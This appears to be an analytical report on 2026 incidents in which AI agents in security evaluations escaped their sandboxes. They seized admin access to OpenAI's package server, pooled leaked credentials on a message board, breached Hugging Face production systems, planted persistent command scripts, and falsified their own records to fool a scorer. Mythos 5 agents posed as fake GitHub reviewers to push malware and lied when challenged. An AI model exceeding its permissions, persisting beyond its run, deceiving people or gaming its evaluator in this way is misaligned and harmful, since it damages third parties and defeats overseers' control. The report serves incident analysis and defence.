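According to OpenAI's timeline, agents solved an intended challenge and captured the flag three minutes before OpenAI began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. OpenAI does not say whether the wider access helped them do so.

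### Twenty-two accounts and a rebuilt cluster

In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. They also disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for their message board and terminated six pods, which are groups of one or more containers that Kubernetes starts and stops as a unit.

The timeline gives creation times for only three administrator accounts, and two of those were on the server that OpenAI had replaced on 6 July. At least 21 of the 22 therefore have no published creation date. If they were all Artifactory accounts, as seems likely, agents probably made them after regaining administrator rights on 13 July. Without the dates, it is impossible to tell whether each account was a new attempt to secure access or whether some agents were repeating what others had already done. The count is better evidence of how much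 staff had to remove than of how much control the agents had gained, because one administrator account gives nearly as much control over the server as 22.

Anyone with the signing key could have made another administrator account, so removing the existing ones would not have been enough. OpenAI blocked the containers' access to Artifactory and later removed the server from that environment. It reinstalled the machines it knew to be compromised and began a full rebuild of the cluster, its managed Kubernetes environment, a database and the storage systems. The 956 secrets were a separate problem, because rebuilding a machine does not invalidate a password that someone has already copied. According to Willison, revocation of affected credentials began on 19 July. OpenAI has not published a count of the secrets it replaced or a date for replacing the signing key.

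The company also withdrew the research model. By 23 July it had shut down every known workload that used models from that family and locked away their weights. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version still running with little traffic. This suggests that a company can have trouble keeping track of its own models when many teams and experiments use them.

### Minutes of work and days of access

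The durations below follow from OpenAI's timeline. Some end points are approximate because the company gives only a date.

| Access | When agents obtained it (UTC) | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two administrator accounts | 26 June, 20:28 and 20:37 | About nine days | Staff took the server offline after an outage |
| Control through plugins | First confirmed use 29 June, 04:55 | Over six days | The same shutdown |
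| One-year access tokens | 9 July, 16:03 | About 11 days of a possible 365 | OpenAI cut the containers off from the server |
| Signing key | 13 July, 08:46 | At least six days | The same cut-off, at the latest |
| Administrator account on the rebuilt server | 19 July, 16:48 | Eight hours | Responders deleted it |

Agents created the second account 22 minutes after they got the administrator access token, and the accounts then existed for about nine days. None of these forms of access ended because a run finished or an agent reached its budget. The agents' budgets varied widely, and some agents could run for days.

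The comparison makes the agents look more efficient than they were, because the 22 minutes exclude the search for the flaw. Agents had been probing Artifactory since at least early May. OpenAI wrote in July that its models had used "a substantial amount of inference compute" to find a way to the internet. It has not published how much compute the search used, and it had Wijk and colleagues redact the sizes of the budgets. A much tighter cap might have ended the runs before they found these flaws, but it would also have defeated much of the purpose of an evaluation designed to see what models can do with a lot of time.

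A tighter cap would have had less effect on the events of 19 July. The resource-intensive work of finding a flaw and extracting the key was already complete, and the new agents only had to find the files and use them. Wijk and colleagues also observed agents with little budget left passing their notes to others that had more. An organisation-wide cap would cover such shared work, but it would have to be low enough to interrupt the whole evaluation, and it would still leave the signing key readable on the server.

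## Leaked access tokens in the attack on Hugging Face

The agents that took over OpenAI's package server also used it to reach the internet, where they found working access tokens belonging to Hugging Face users. People had left these tokens on public web pages. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents used some of them, together with flaws in Hugging Face's software, to break into parts of its production infrastructure.

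On Hugging Face, an access token lets its holder act as the user who created it. If the token allows writing, the holder can upload datasets, create repositories and start small hosted applications in that user's name. The token is a single line of text, and it keeps working after someone copies it. A thousand runs can therefore use the same token, whereas only one run can use a given hour of computing time.

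### Six access tokens and two relays in May

The first known uses of leaked tokens came two months before the attack. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that its environment lacked, and it left a note on the package server asking other agents to upload it. The next day, another agent that needed the same file searched for it on Hugging Face using a user's exposed access token.

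On 26 May, according to OpenAI, agents found six exposed access tokens and used them to write to Hugging Face. They wrote their first file at 20:04 UTC. By 20:49 they had set up a relay, a small application that ran on Hugging Face's servers and forwarded their requests to other websites. They first used it to search the web for a file they had been trying to download. At 21:08 they set up a second relay under another user's account.

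Both relays ran on Hugging Face's machines under other people's names, so they could have kept working after the agents' runs ended. OpenAI does not say when the relays were removed or when the six access tokens were revoked. It has found no evidence connecting them to the July attack.

Agents may have done more in May than OpenAI's report describes. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports the findings of Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher. He found evidence that agents had taken over two user accounts and, from 13 May, used them to send unusually formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. He and others who examined the evidence thought the activity resembled a search for weak points, though they saw no sign that it led to a breach. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event and had told Hugging Face privately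 about the activity Wiedermann-Moeller reported. The only 13 May activity mentioned in OpenAI's August report is the search for the protein file, so the report's figures for exposed credentials are best treated as minimums.

### A message board for credentials

The note about the protein file started a message board. Other agents exploring the package server found such notes and added their own requests. They used the credential OpenAI had given them for installing packages, so the board did not depend on a flaw in the server. SC Media's *Black Hat 2026* (2026), which reports a talk by two OpenAI employees, describes the board as open to agents running different models in different evaluations.

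The board disappeared when staff replaced the server on 6 July. Two days later, agents began another by creating folders whose names were the messages. Wijk and colleagues write that this took only the permissions needed to install packages. The most popular board began at about 23:00 UTC on 8 July, when an agent asked for help with a task it had judged impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

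The board enlarged the effective authority of every agent that could read it. If Pᵢ is the set of permissions carried by the credentials that agent i posted, that authority included

P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ … ∪ Pₙ,

provided that the credentials still worked and the agent had a route to the internet, which agents on the board also shared. An agent could begin its run with none of these permissions and acquire all of them for the price of reading a few messages. In one case, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol took a Hugging Face production credential from the board and used it to read ten rows of a protected dataset.

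Agents also made rules for what they shared. An agent could post a "hold" to reserve something or a "veto" to stop a plan. One agent that had obtained credentials for a cloud service saw that no hold applied to them and concluded that it was free to check what they gave access to. The company that owned the credentials had no part in these rules. The rules did sometimes restrain agents. When one agent asked whether to email a dataset's owner from an account it had found on a hijacked machine, another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent complied.

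Anyone on the board could post under any name. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action, some agents began signing their messages with their own keys. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. They had in effect started issuing credentials to each other, though at least one appears to have acted on a signature without checking it.

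### Fourteen access tokens, or two

The search for Hugging Face credentials began on 9 July. The agent that had started the board found a dataset on Hugging Face that seemed to contain other agents' attempts at similar tasks, but the dataset's owner had to approve each reader. The agent asked on the board whether anyone had a Hugging Face credential. At about 09:40 the next morning, an agent that had taken up the request found credentials in a public dataset and posted them.

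OpenAI counts 14 valid access tokens, all with write permission, while Wijk and colleagues write that the agent "quickly found two working credentials". Both accounts give almost the same minute for the discovery, so they must describe the same event. Neither publication explains the difference. The agent may have tested two tokens before the rest, or the AI agents that summarised the transcripts for Wijk and colleagues may have missed some. The difference matters little to how much control the attacking agents gained, since one token with write permission was enough to upload files to Hugging Face.

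The agents wanted this access mainly because they had misunderstood how OpenAI would score them. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to compute the flags that ExploitGym required. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would check their transcripts for how they had obtained each flag. They hoped to find details of this scorer on Hugging Face, and some altered the records of their own actions in case the scorer checked them. OpenAI's scorer did not check transcripts, so, as far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, the computed flags alone would have earned full marks.

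### From user accounts to clusters

For most of 10 July, the new credentials gave the agents little more access than ordinary user accounts. The agents requested access to restricted datasets, and a few owners granted it. Hugging Face rejected some of the agents' requests as automated traffic. Early on 11 July, the agent that had posted the access tokens found a flaw in the service that displays datasets. Agents used the flaw to obtain credentials for the production environment, less than 20 hours after the first access tokens appeared on the board.

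The table follows the growth in access, using the times in OpenAI's report.

| Time (UTC) | What agents had gained | What it let them do |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July, 09:41 | Users' access tokens | Upload and change files in those users' names |
| 11 July, 05:04 | Production credentials, now on the board | Read some internal and private data |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Commands on a production machine | Collect the credentials that the machine held |
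| 11 July, 20:18 | A key to the company's VPN | Add a machine to its private network |
| About midnight | A credential for managing clusters | See about 54 listed destinations and read one cluster's inventory |
| Early 12 July | A privileged pod in another cluster | Reach the machine underneath it |
| 12 July, 22:59 | An outside machine on the VPN | Reach source code that the private network had protected |

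A VPN, or virtual private network, lets approved machines reach systems that are closed to the rest of the internet. The machine that agents enrolled was a sandbox belonging to neither company. A customer had rented it from Modal, a cloud computing provider, and agents had taken control of it on 9 July. Modal has confirmed that its own platform was not affected.

OpenAI describes the access gained around midnight as equivalent to an administrator's, but by its detailed account the agents could only read an inventory with it. The pod they created in the cluster is better evidence of real control, because they could reach the file system of the machine that ran it. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code in one pod to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours. They ran commands on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

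Some credentials were too narrow in scope for the agents to get any further with them. One agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol obtained a production machine's temporary credential. The agent could use it to read information about that machine and its pod, but Hugging Face's systems refused the agent's requests for the wider cluster's secrets.

In other cases, an agent had more control than it used. Wijk and colleagues found one with a key that let it restart or delete Hugging Face's running machines. The agent wrote that doing so would pose "huge ethical risks" and did not use the key to do either, although it went on using other stolen credentials. Hugging Face could still have lost those machines while the key worked, because another agent might have chosen differently.

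On the evening of 11 July, an agent placed a small script on some of the compromised machines. Every five seconds, the script looked for new instructions in a public dataset on Hugging Face, carried them out and uploaded the results. The agents did not have to connect to the machines again, and the script used no text tokens while it waited. It would have kept checking for instructions even after the agent that installed it stopped. A separate run read four of the uploaded result files without contacting the machines that produced them.

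On 9 July the agents also found a leaked credential for a customer's account at a storage service that OpenAI calls Organization 1. For four days they used the account to store stolen credentials and attack software, and anything they put there remained after a run ended. OpenAI found no harm to the service beyond this use of the account. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* (2026) reports that agents used exposed credentials for four accounts, including this one, at four services besides Hugging Face. Two of those credentials gave read-only access.

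Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, confirms unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site. On 13 July, agents used a stolen key to propose a change to one of the company's private repositories, but the change never reached production.

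### How investigators counted the agents

The figures for the board come from Wijk and colleagues, a team of two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research. Both organisations study AI safety. The team spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between late July and mid-August. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their text. They state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

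At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These turned out to cover only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts of agents that had used the board, including some from the first set. To test whether the collection was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They found the exact action behind 93 messages and a likely author for six more, so they probably missed few of the agents that posted.

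The figure of 700 attackers is less certain. It comes from an AI classifier, and some of those agents may have taken part only briefly. The classifier ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues caught it making mistakes and adopting the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They did not notice it misleading them on purpose, but could not rule this out.

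Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined the attack. This does not show that reading the board caused them to join, because agents usually found the board while looking for a way to cheat on an impossible task and so were already inclined to break the rules. Most of the agents OpenAI launched never used the board. The agents' written reasoning does show that the board had some influence. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but continued, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it."

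The classifier also labelled the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It marked 97 as interested in the scorer, 66 as interested in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels in detail. Their remit did not cover how training produced this behaviour, how far the intruders got or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so the table above relies on the companies' own accounts.

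### What the budgets limited

Agents on the board used the differences between their budgets. About ten hours after the board began, an agent joined with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger remaining budget. The founder wrote in its reasoning that the newcomer could "take over research", and posted its notes as compressed files. The newcomer then organised hundreds of other agents in the effort to fool the scorer. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. The founder's budget still limited its own run, but the project no longer depended on that run.

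Long-running agents also recruited agents that had almost used up their budgets for experiments that could ruin the recruits' chances of finishing their own tasks, such as shutting down the program they were supposed to attack. One recruit had second thoughts and tried to delay. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that it had little left to lose and that the result would "save hundreds". The recruit's reasoning suggests that it went ahead. Even an agent with a very large budget left agreed to end its run early for an experiment.

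Small budgets therefore made some agents readier to take risks for the others. They also do little to stop a large group from finding a credential, as a hypothetical calculation shows. Suppose each run has a chance q of finding a working credential before its budget runs out, and that N runs search independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ.

If q is one in a thousand and N is 10,000, the chance that at least one run gets a credential is more than 99.99%. If the operator halves every budget and this halves q, the chance is still 99.3%. About five of the 10,000 runs would then get a credential on their own, but if they could share it on a message board, every run that read the board would have it. With only 1,200 runs, halving the budgets would reduce the chance more, from 70% to 45%.

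The length of a run still mattered. OpenAI varied how much reasoning its agents could use and found that those with more were more likely to take part in the board. More reasoning may make an agent more inventive, or it may keep the agent running long enough to come across the board. OpenAI's comparison does not show which explanation is right, but under either one a tighter cap would have kept some agents away. For example, the founder of the main board posted its first message seven hours after discovering that it could create folders on the server. A six-hour limit would probably have prevented that message. However, other agents had started a smaller board about five hours earlier.

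The clearest evidence that stopping runs slows an attack comes from 12 July. At about 01:30 UTC, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, and the attack's eleven most important coordinators were all gone by early that morning. Activity fell sharply. Wijk and colleagues do not know the cause, but they doubt that the agents ran out of budget, because they belonged to batches that had started at different times and nobody on the board had mentioned that many budgets were about to run out together. Something outside the agents probably ended their runs.

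The agents that remained still had the credentials and kept gaining access. On the afternoon of 12 July, they collected database credentials and dozens of keys for other companies' services. Agents had obtained the VPN key on the evening of 11 July, five hours before the mass exit. Almost 27 hours after obtaining it, they used it to enrol the machine at Modal, and two hours later they downloaded Hugging Face's source code.

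### Revocation on 13 July

Hugging Face ended the intrusion after its monitoring detected the attack. On 13 July, its security team locked the agents out and asked Modal to close off the hijacked sandbox. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) dates the last recorded action to 14:14 UTC that day, after the team had cut network access. According to SecurityBrief UK, Hugging Face also removed what the attackers had left on its clusters, rebuilt the compromised machines and revoked credentials. Revoking credentials alone would not have stopped a script already running.

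Copies of the stolen credentials remained in the storage account at Organization 1. OpenAI's staff found them on 20 July and contacted Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI does not say how many credentials there were or whether the others still worked. The discovery helped settle who was responsible, because Hugging Face had found the same account in its own investigation.

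Wijk and colleagues quote three agents that encountered credentials that no longer worked. The first noticed that its access token for a software repository had expired, considered making another, and decided to wait. The second received an error from a service it had been using, attributed it to heavy traffic, and planned to wait until the service recovered. The third concluded that its Hugging Face credential was invalid and posted a notice on the board to tell others. In the quoted passages, none of the three considered that Hugging Face might have discovered the attack.

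## Accounts and invented identities in tests by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

In 2026, agents in tests by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced AI models, opened accounts on public websites and used some of them to pose as people. The agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly acted through other people's accounts, using access tokens that the owners had leaked. An owner who notices this can revoke the token. When an agent opens an account itself, no such owner exists, and the service treats whoever registered the account as its rightful owner.

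### What an account adds to a credential

An account is the record that holds a credential's rights. Most accounts let their holder issue further credentials and also have a recovery route, such as an email address where the service sends a link for setting a new password. Whoever controls that address can get back into the account after losing every other credential for it. To shut the holder out, the service has to disable the account or change the recovery route, because revoking access tokens is not enough.

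Account recovery also makes accounts depend on each other. If a website requires an email address and the email provider requires a phone number, whoever has the phone number can recover the email address and, with it, the website account. If the website closes the account, the holder still has the email address and can use it to register somewhere else.

An account also has a name and a history, which matter mostly to other people. They can write to the name, argue with it and come to trust it, and public websites don't show whether two names belong to one person. People and services use the history (when the account was opened and what it has been used for since) to help decide how closely to check its work. According to Red Sky Alliance, GitHub doesn't run automated checks on a first-time contributor's code until someone from the project approves them. An agent can't create an old account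 in a single run, but it can open an account that later runs can use after it has aged.

### AISI's runs of 25–28 July

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs by seven models from a comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that an agent must break into to find a flag. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Agents running on Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offers only to selected users, took 17 of these. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

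Such actions occurred in nine of AISI's 43 runs of Mythos 5 (21%) and one of its 35 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). These percentages should not be treated as the models' normal rates, or even as a fair comparison between them. Some runs had a faulty prompt, and agents in some later runs found and used what earlier ones had left, so the runs were not independent.

AISI had deliberately made the test conditions permissive to find out the most the models could do. The agents had open internet access so that they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' classifiers for dangerous hacking activity. According to OpenAI (2026), the prompt identified the simulated networks that the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but it did not explain how they could use the internet or tell them not to deceive people.

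In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt also implied that no legitimate solution existed. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* explains that the prompt marked the intended entry point as out of scope. Apparently impossible tasks had also preceded much of the rule-breaking at OpenAI. But they cannot fully explain what happened here, because AISI found that some agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended.

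Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, concluded from the prompt AISI has published that the models broke no rules but found loopholes in them. This is a reasonable reading of the instructions about the internet, but GitHub's terms of service also apply to any account on the site, whatever a prompt leaves out. GitHub has confirmed that some of the agents' actions violated those terms.

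### Two accounts posing as two people

The most serious case was a Mythos 5 run that lasted more than 30 hours. The agent could not find a way into the simulated network, so it searched GitHub for words connected with the fictional target. It found an unrelated open-source project with one of those words in its name and apparently mistook it for part of the exercise. It created a GitHub account and proposed a change to the project's code that contained hidden malicious instructions. The change would take effect only if one of the people who run the project accepted it.

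Another GitHub user warned publicly that the change contained malware. The agent denied this and edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It then used a second account, under a different name, to claim to have reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. The first account thanked the second for its "independent verification". Willison (2026) reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report that summarises the agent's reasoning. It shows that the agent planned to wait a few minutes before posting the second comment so that it would not look coordinated. The agent also emailed both maintainers under other invented names.

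The maintainer refused the change. The agent gained some access elsewhere when a suspicious member of the public ran some of its code in an isolated container to see what the code did. According to Chaos Labs, the agent briefly had full rights in that container and looked for GitHub credentials but found none.

A false reviewer is useful because code review relies on independent judgement. Suppose a project accepts any change that two reviewers approve, and each reviewer has a 10% chance of missing malicious code. Two independent reviewers would both miss it 1% of the time. If the change's author secretly controls one of them, the chance that the code gets in rises to 10%. In the real case, the second account could not approve anything, so the agent could only try to influence the maintainer.

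AISI cannot yet say when the agent understood it was dealing with real people, or how strongly it believed it was in a fictional scenario. The planned delay is still good evidence that the agent wanted its reader to think there were two authors when there was only one, whether or not it thought the reader was real.

### An account handed from run to run

An agent in another Mythos 5 run left 145 repositories and four organisations (shared accounts that can own repositories) on GitHub, by Chaos Labs' count. The agent also left an access token for its account where anyone could read it. Agents in other runs found the token, took control of the account and used one of its repositories as a message board.

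The agent may have exposed the access token by accident or on purpose. AISI found that one agent had offered to collaborate with others working on the same challenge and had left instructions for reusing its accounts, which makes a deliberate handover plausible. At OpenAI, agents in separate runs had left each other messages and keys on the company's own package server, whereas here they used a public website that any run with internet access could reach.

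One of the agents that used the access token ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, another company's model. OpenAI reports that this agent also attempted account recovery, but does not report that it succeeded. With control of the recovery route, the agent could have kept the account after someone revoked the token. It then registered its own accounts with outside providers of domain name services and of services that make a program on a closed machine reachable from the internet.

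The agent used the second kind of service to make a server on its test machine reachable from the internet. The server was meant to help it break into the simulated network, but the set-up did not work. Because the test machine was temporary, the server disappeared when the evaluation ended. The accounts with the outside providers did not depend on that machine, and OpenAI does not report what happened to them.

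On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving a test machine and terminated every run within an hour. The agents' accounts remained because they were on other companies' servers. AISI later worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left. A reader commenting under Schneier's post, apparently drawing on AISI's technical report, lists running out of text tokens as one reason Mythos 5 did not find the flag in any of these runs. If so, budgets ended some of the runs but also left the accounts in place.

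### A PyPI account and 15 systems

Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents a few days earlier, on 30 July. It had searched 141,006 of its evaluation runs after OpenAI's first announcement about Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which agents broke into the systems of three real organisations. All six used environments from Irregular, a company that helps AI developers run security tests. According to the prompts, the agents had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it to them. The usual classifiers were off, as in AISI's tests.

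Two of the three incidents involved existing systems and credentials. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 agents attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. They obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. An agent running on an internal research model broke into another company's application and stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic does not report that any of these agents opened an account.

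The third incident did involve new accounts. An agent running on Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, because it expected the fictional target to install it. Publishing required a PyPI account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. The agent found no free phone number, and it tried and failed to get the money to pay for one. It eventually got an email address for free, registered with PyPI and published the package.

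Anthropic (2026) published a longer assessment in September, with a numbered timeline of the agent's 1,881 actions.

| Actions | What the agent was doing |
|---|---|
| 60–69 | Deciding to publish a malicious package |
| 85–300 | Trying email providers |
| 300–560 | Looking for a phone number, and briefly for money |
| 1,395–1,450 | Publishing the package, which outside systems installed |
| 1,456–1,560 | Collecting credentials and using them on a real company |
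| 1,685–1,881 | Preparing another malicious package |

The agent therefore spent about 475 actions, a quarter of the run, looking for an email address and a phone number. That is far more than it takes to fill in a form, which supports the use of budgets. A cap of 1,000 actions would have ended this run before the agent published anything. But nearly all of those 475 actions resulted from the checks these particular websites made. On a site that asked for less, the agent could have got an account much sooner, within the same cap. A limit on money alone would not have helped, since the agent had no money and found a way to register without it.

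PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, by which time 15 systems had run it. Anthropic now believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware, so the incident was less harmful than the number suggests. However, one of the systems leaked its credentials to the agent, which used them to get into the database of the company that owned the system.

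### Why registering seemed harmless

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the agents' false belief that they were in a simulation. By September it had become more critical of its models, especially Mythos 5. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result the agent had received during the run, without the context, and asked whether that result came from a real system. The copies classified 79% of the results as evidence of a real system. During the run, the agent had clearly identified such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic concludes that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing with the task.

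The model seems to have justified the registration easily. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from action 81, just before its long search for an email address, and asked how likely the target was to be real. It answered 5%. When asked why it was carrying on, it lowered the figure to 1–2% or less and argued that registering a throwaway account was not itself the harmful act. It also said it would stop if it met an identity check that looked genuine.

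Like the "confession" at PocketOS, these answers are weak evidence of what led to the original action. The argument is still tempting, because opening an account is ordinary and any harm comes later. The promise to stop is harder to believe, because in the original run the agent needed a phone number and spent a large part of 260 actions trying to get one.

Anthropic also tested whether a written reminder would have helped. It wrote a message saying that only the systems and accounts named in the task were in scope, and inserted it into the record of the run near points where the agent had acted harmfully. The model stopped immediately 90% of the time if the message was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since then. An instruction not to open accounts might therefore work at the start of a run but have much less effect by the time the agent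 has a use for one.

### The fourth incident

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which it had found among runs with internet access that its first search missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after failing to abort its task. OffSeq (2026), a brief secondary summary, mentions stored passwords, wider privileges and changed account settings, but no new accounts. On that evidence, the agent took over existing access rather than creating a new identity. Changed settings can still outlast a run, particularly passwords or recovery addresses, but OffSeq does not specify which settings the agent changed.

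Anthropic did not detect this incident for about seven months. The earliest of the other three incidents dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions, so they had no reason to revoke the stolen credentials until Anthropic contacted them on 27 July. Any credentials that had not expired probably still worked at that point.

### How long the accounts lasted

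AISI's *Incident Report* and Anthropic's July post give no closing date for any account. The table shows what they and OpenAI report about how each account ended.

| Account | Opened by an agent running on | What is known about its end |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub account that proposed the change | Mythos 5, in AISI's test | In use until 28 July at the latest; AISI and GitHub then removed what the agents had left |
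| GitHub account that endorsed the change | Mythos 5, in the same run | The same |
| GitHub account reused by other runs | Mythos 5, in another of AISI's runs | The same |
| Accounts with the two kinds of outside provider | GPT-5.6 Sol, in AISI's test | The server ended with the evaluation; no end reported for the accounts |
| Email and PyPI accounts | Mythos 5, in Anthropic's test | PyPI removed the package after about an hour; no end reported for the accounts |

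AISI's evaluation began on 25 July, so the three GitHub accounts were at most about three days old when the runs ended. They may have existed for some days afterwards, while AISI and GitHub cleaned up. The hour in the last row is how long the package was available. The PyPI account could have lasted much longer, because removing a package does not by itself close the account that published it. The agent was preparing another package when its session timed out, so it evidently still expected to be able to publish, from the same account or a new one.

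### Refused registrations and the price of a person

On 10 July, OpenAI's agents tried to register at Hugging Face, but the site refused them as bots. This did little to hold them back, because they found the leaked access tokens the same day, and checks on new accounts do not stop someone who has a working credential for an existing one.

An agent that can make payments can also hire a person to pass such checks. In a 2026 study of a marketplace for hired help, the price was $12–15 per account. Unlike the 1.4 cents of text tokens in the earlier example of a one-year API key, this purchase would register on a spending cap that counts payments to outsiders. The caps that AI companies offer on the use of their models generally count only what the customer pays for the models.

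A cap would prevent the purchase only if it were below the $15 price of an account. The sample contract by Ye and Tan allows $5 of external cost, which is too little. An account would use three quarters of a $20 cap and 3% of a $500 cap. With the limit of $50,000 per order that Mohammadi and Bindschaedler used in their simulation, a purchasing agent could buy 3,333 accounts in a single order. Agents doing real work often need an allowance of hundreds or thousands of dollars, within which $15 looks like any other small expense.

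## Scheduled jobs and background processes that outlast the task

Unlike an account, which does nothing until someone signs in, a persistent job keeps acting after the run that created it ends. Agents gained this kind of control through plugins on OpenAI's package server and a script on Hugging Face's machines. They also set up persistent jobs in everyday use, because agent developers offer scheduling as a feature.

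### Schedules, services and heartbeats

A scheduled task starts a program at set times. On many servers a program called cron does this, so people often call such tasks cron jobs. A background service is a program that stays running so it can respond to events, and the operating system can often restart it after a crash. Neither needs a language model to run. Some agents also have a heartbeat, a timer that prompts the model at regular intervals to check whether there is anything to do.

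OpenClaw, an open-source program for running a personal AI assistant, has a gateway that runs continuously on the owner's machine. Every 30 minutes by default, the gateway sends a "heartbeat", a prompt telling the model to read a checklist, which might include looking for urgent emails. If nothing needs attention, the model replies with a set phrase, which the gateway hides. The checklist is an ordinary file that the agent can rewrite if the owner asks. A new line changes what the agent does at every later heartbeat, so the agent can take on a permanent duty without starting a new process.

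Heartbeats do use text tokens, because each one is a full turn of the agent. OpenClaw's documentation estimates that a heartbeat takes about 100,000 text tokens if it includes the whole conversation so far, and 2,000 to 5,000 if it starts a fresh session. At $4 per million text tokens, the input price used earlier for Claude Opus 5.5, 48 heartbeats a day would cost $19.20 with the full history and between 38 and 96 cents without it. An owner would soon notice the larger bill, but with the cheaper setting the agent still wakes just as often and can use the same tools.

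OpenClaw has its own scheduler for tasks that need to run at an exact time. According to OpenClaw, scheduled jobs survive a restart but start only while the gateway is running, and a job can send its output to a chat, to another program or nowhere. OpenClaw's *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)* states that every scheduled run creates a record and that a one-off job normally deletes itself once it succeeds. Heartbeats create no such record, although they may still appear in the session transcript. An owner who looks only at the chat may therefore see no sign of scheduled runs or heartbeats.

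Commercial coding agents have similar features. Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* recommends scheduled prompts in Claude Code for watching a software release or checking on a long build. These prompts belong to a single session, and the blogger rickhigh notes in *Claude Code* that they delete themselves after seven days. Desktop tasks, however, survive a restart, and cloud tasks run on Anthropic's servers even when the user's computer is off.

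Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* describes automations that have access to the user's code repositories and connected services. In one example, the agent picks the top bug from a list every night at 2 a.m., attempts a fix and drafts a change for review. If the team abandons the project and nobody deletes the routine, its access becomes standing access, like the key for the nightly sales report.

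Some products limit what a scheduled run can schedule. Nous Research's agent Hermes does not let scheduled runs create further scheduled jobs, because jobs could otherwise multiply without limit. Hermes also supports jobs that don't call a model.

### What went wrong with scheduling in *Agents of Chaos*

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about jobs that agents leave behind in everyday use. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with six OpenClaw agents and tried to make them fail. Four of the agents ran on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent ran continuously on a virtual machine, with its own storage and email account. It could run any command its account permitted and edit its own operating instructions, and some agents had administrator rights. Each agent had an owner, but other people could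 also send it messages.

Scheduling was unreliable for much of the study. Tasks often failed to start, and some agents, including one called Ash, had no working cron jobs for the first few days. An upgrade on 10 February fixed part of the problem. Often a person had to notice that a task had not run, then restart it or tell the agent to check its email. When one researcher complained about his emails, Ash reported that its email-checking program had last run more than ten hours earlier.

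Nous Research's *Cron Internals* describes a stricter design, in which every scheduled occurrence either runs or leaves a log entry explaining why it was skipped. Without that entry, an owner can easily mistake a failing job for a deleted one, and the job may later start working again after an upgrade.

The agents also made little use of scheduling for purposes of their own. An agent with a long-term goal could have put the steps in its checklist and worked through them over successive heartbeats, but the agents usually asked people for detailed instructions, even when told to act independently. The bugs may explain some of this, but even after the upgrade, Shapira and colleagues did not see agents pursue goals this way without explicit instructions. This counts against the idea that any agent with a scheduler will use it to keep itself running, though the observation covers only two models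 from early 2026, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Background processes started for short requests

Persistent jobs appeared when people made requests with no clear end. The researchers became interested in loops after an owner shut down an agent called Flux, which seemed to be stuck in an endless exchange with another agent. In fact, a user had been prompting both agents every few messages. The researchers then tried four times to produce a real loop, using requests from someone who did not own the agents.

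In the first attempt, the user asked Ash to keep checking for recently changed files until nothing changed. Ash found one such file, waited about three minutes, concluded that the files were stable and stopped.

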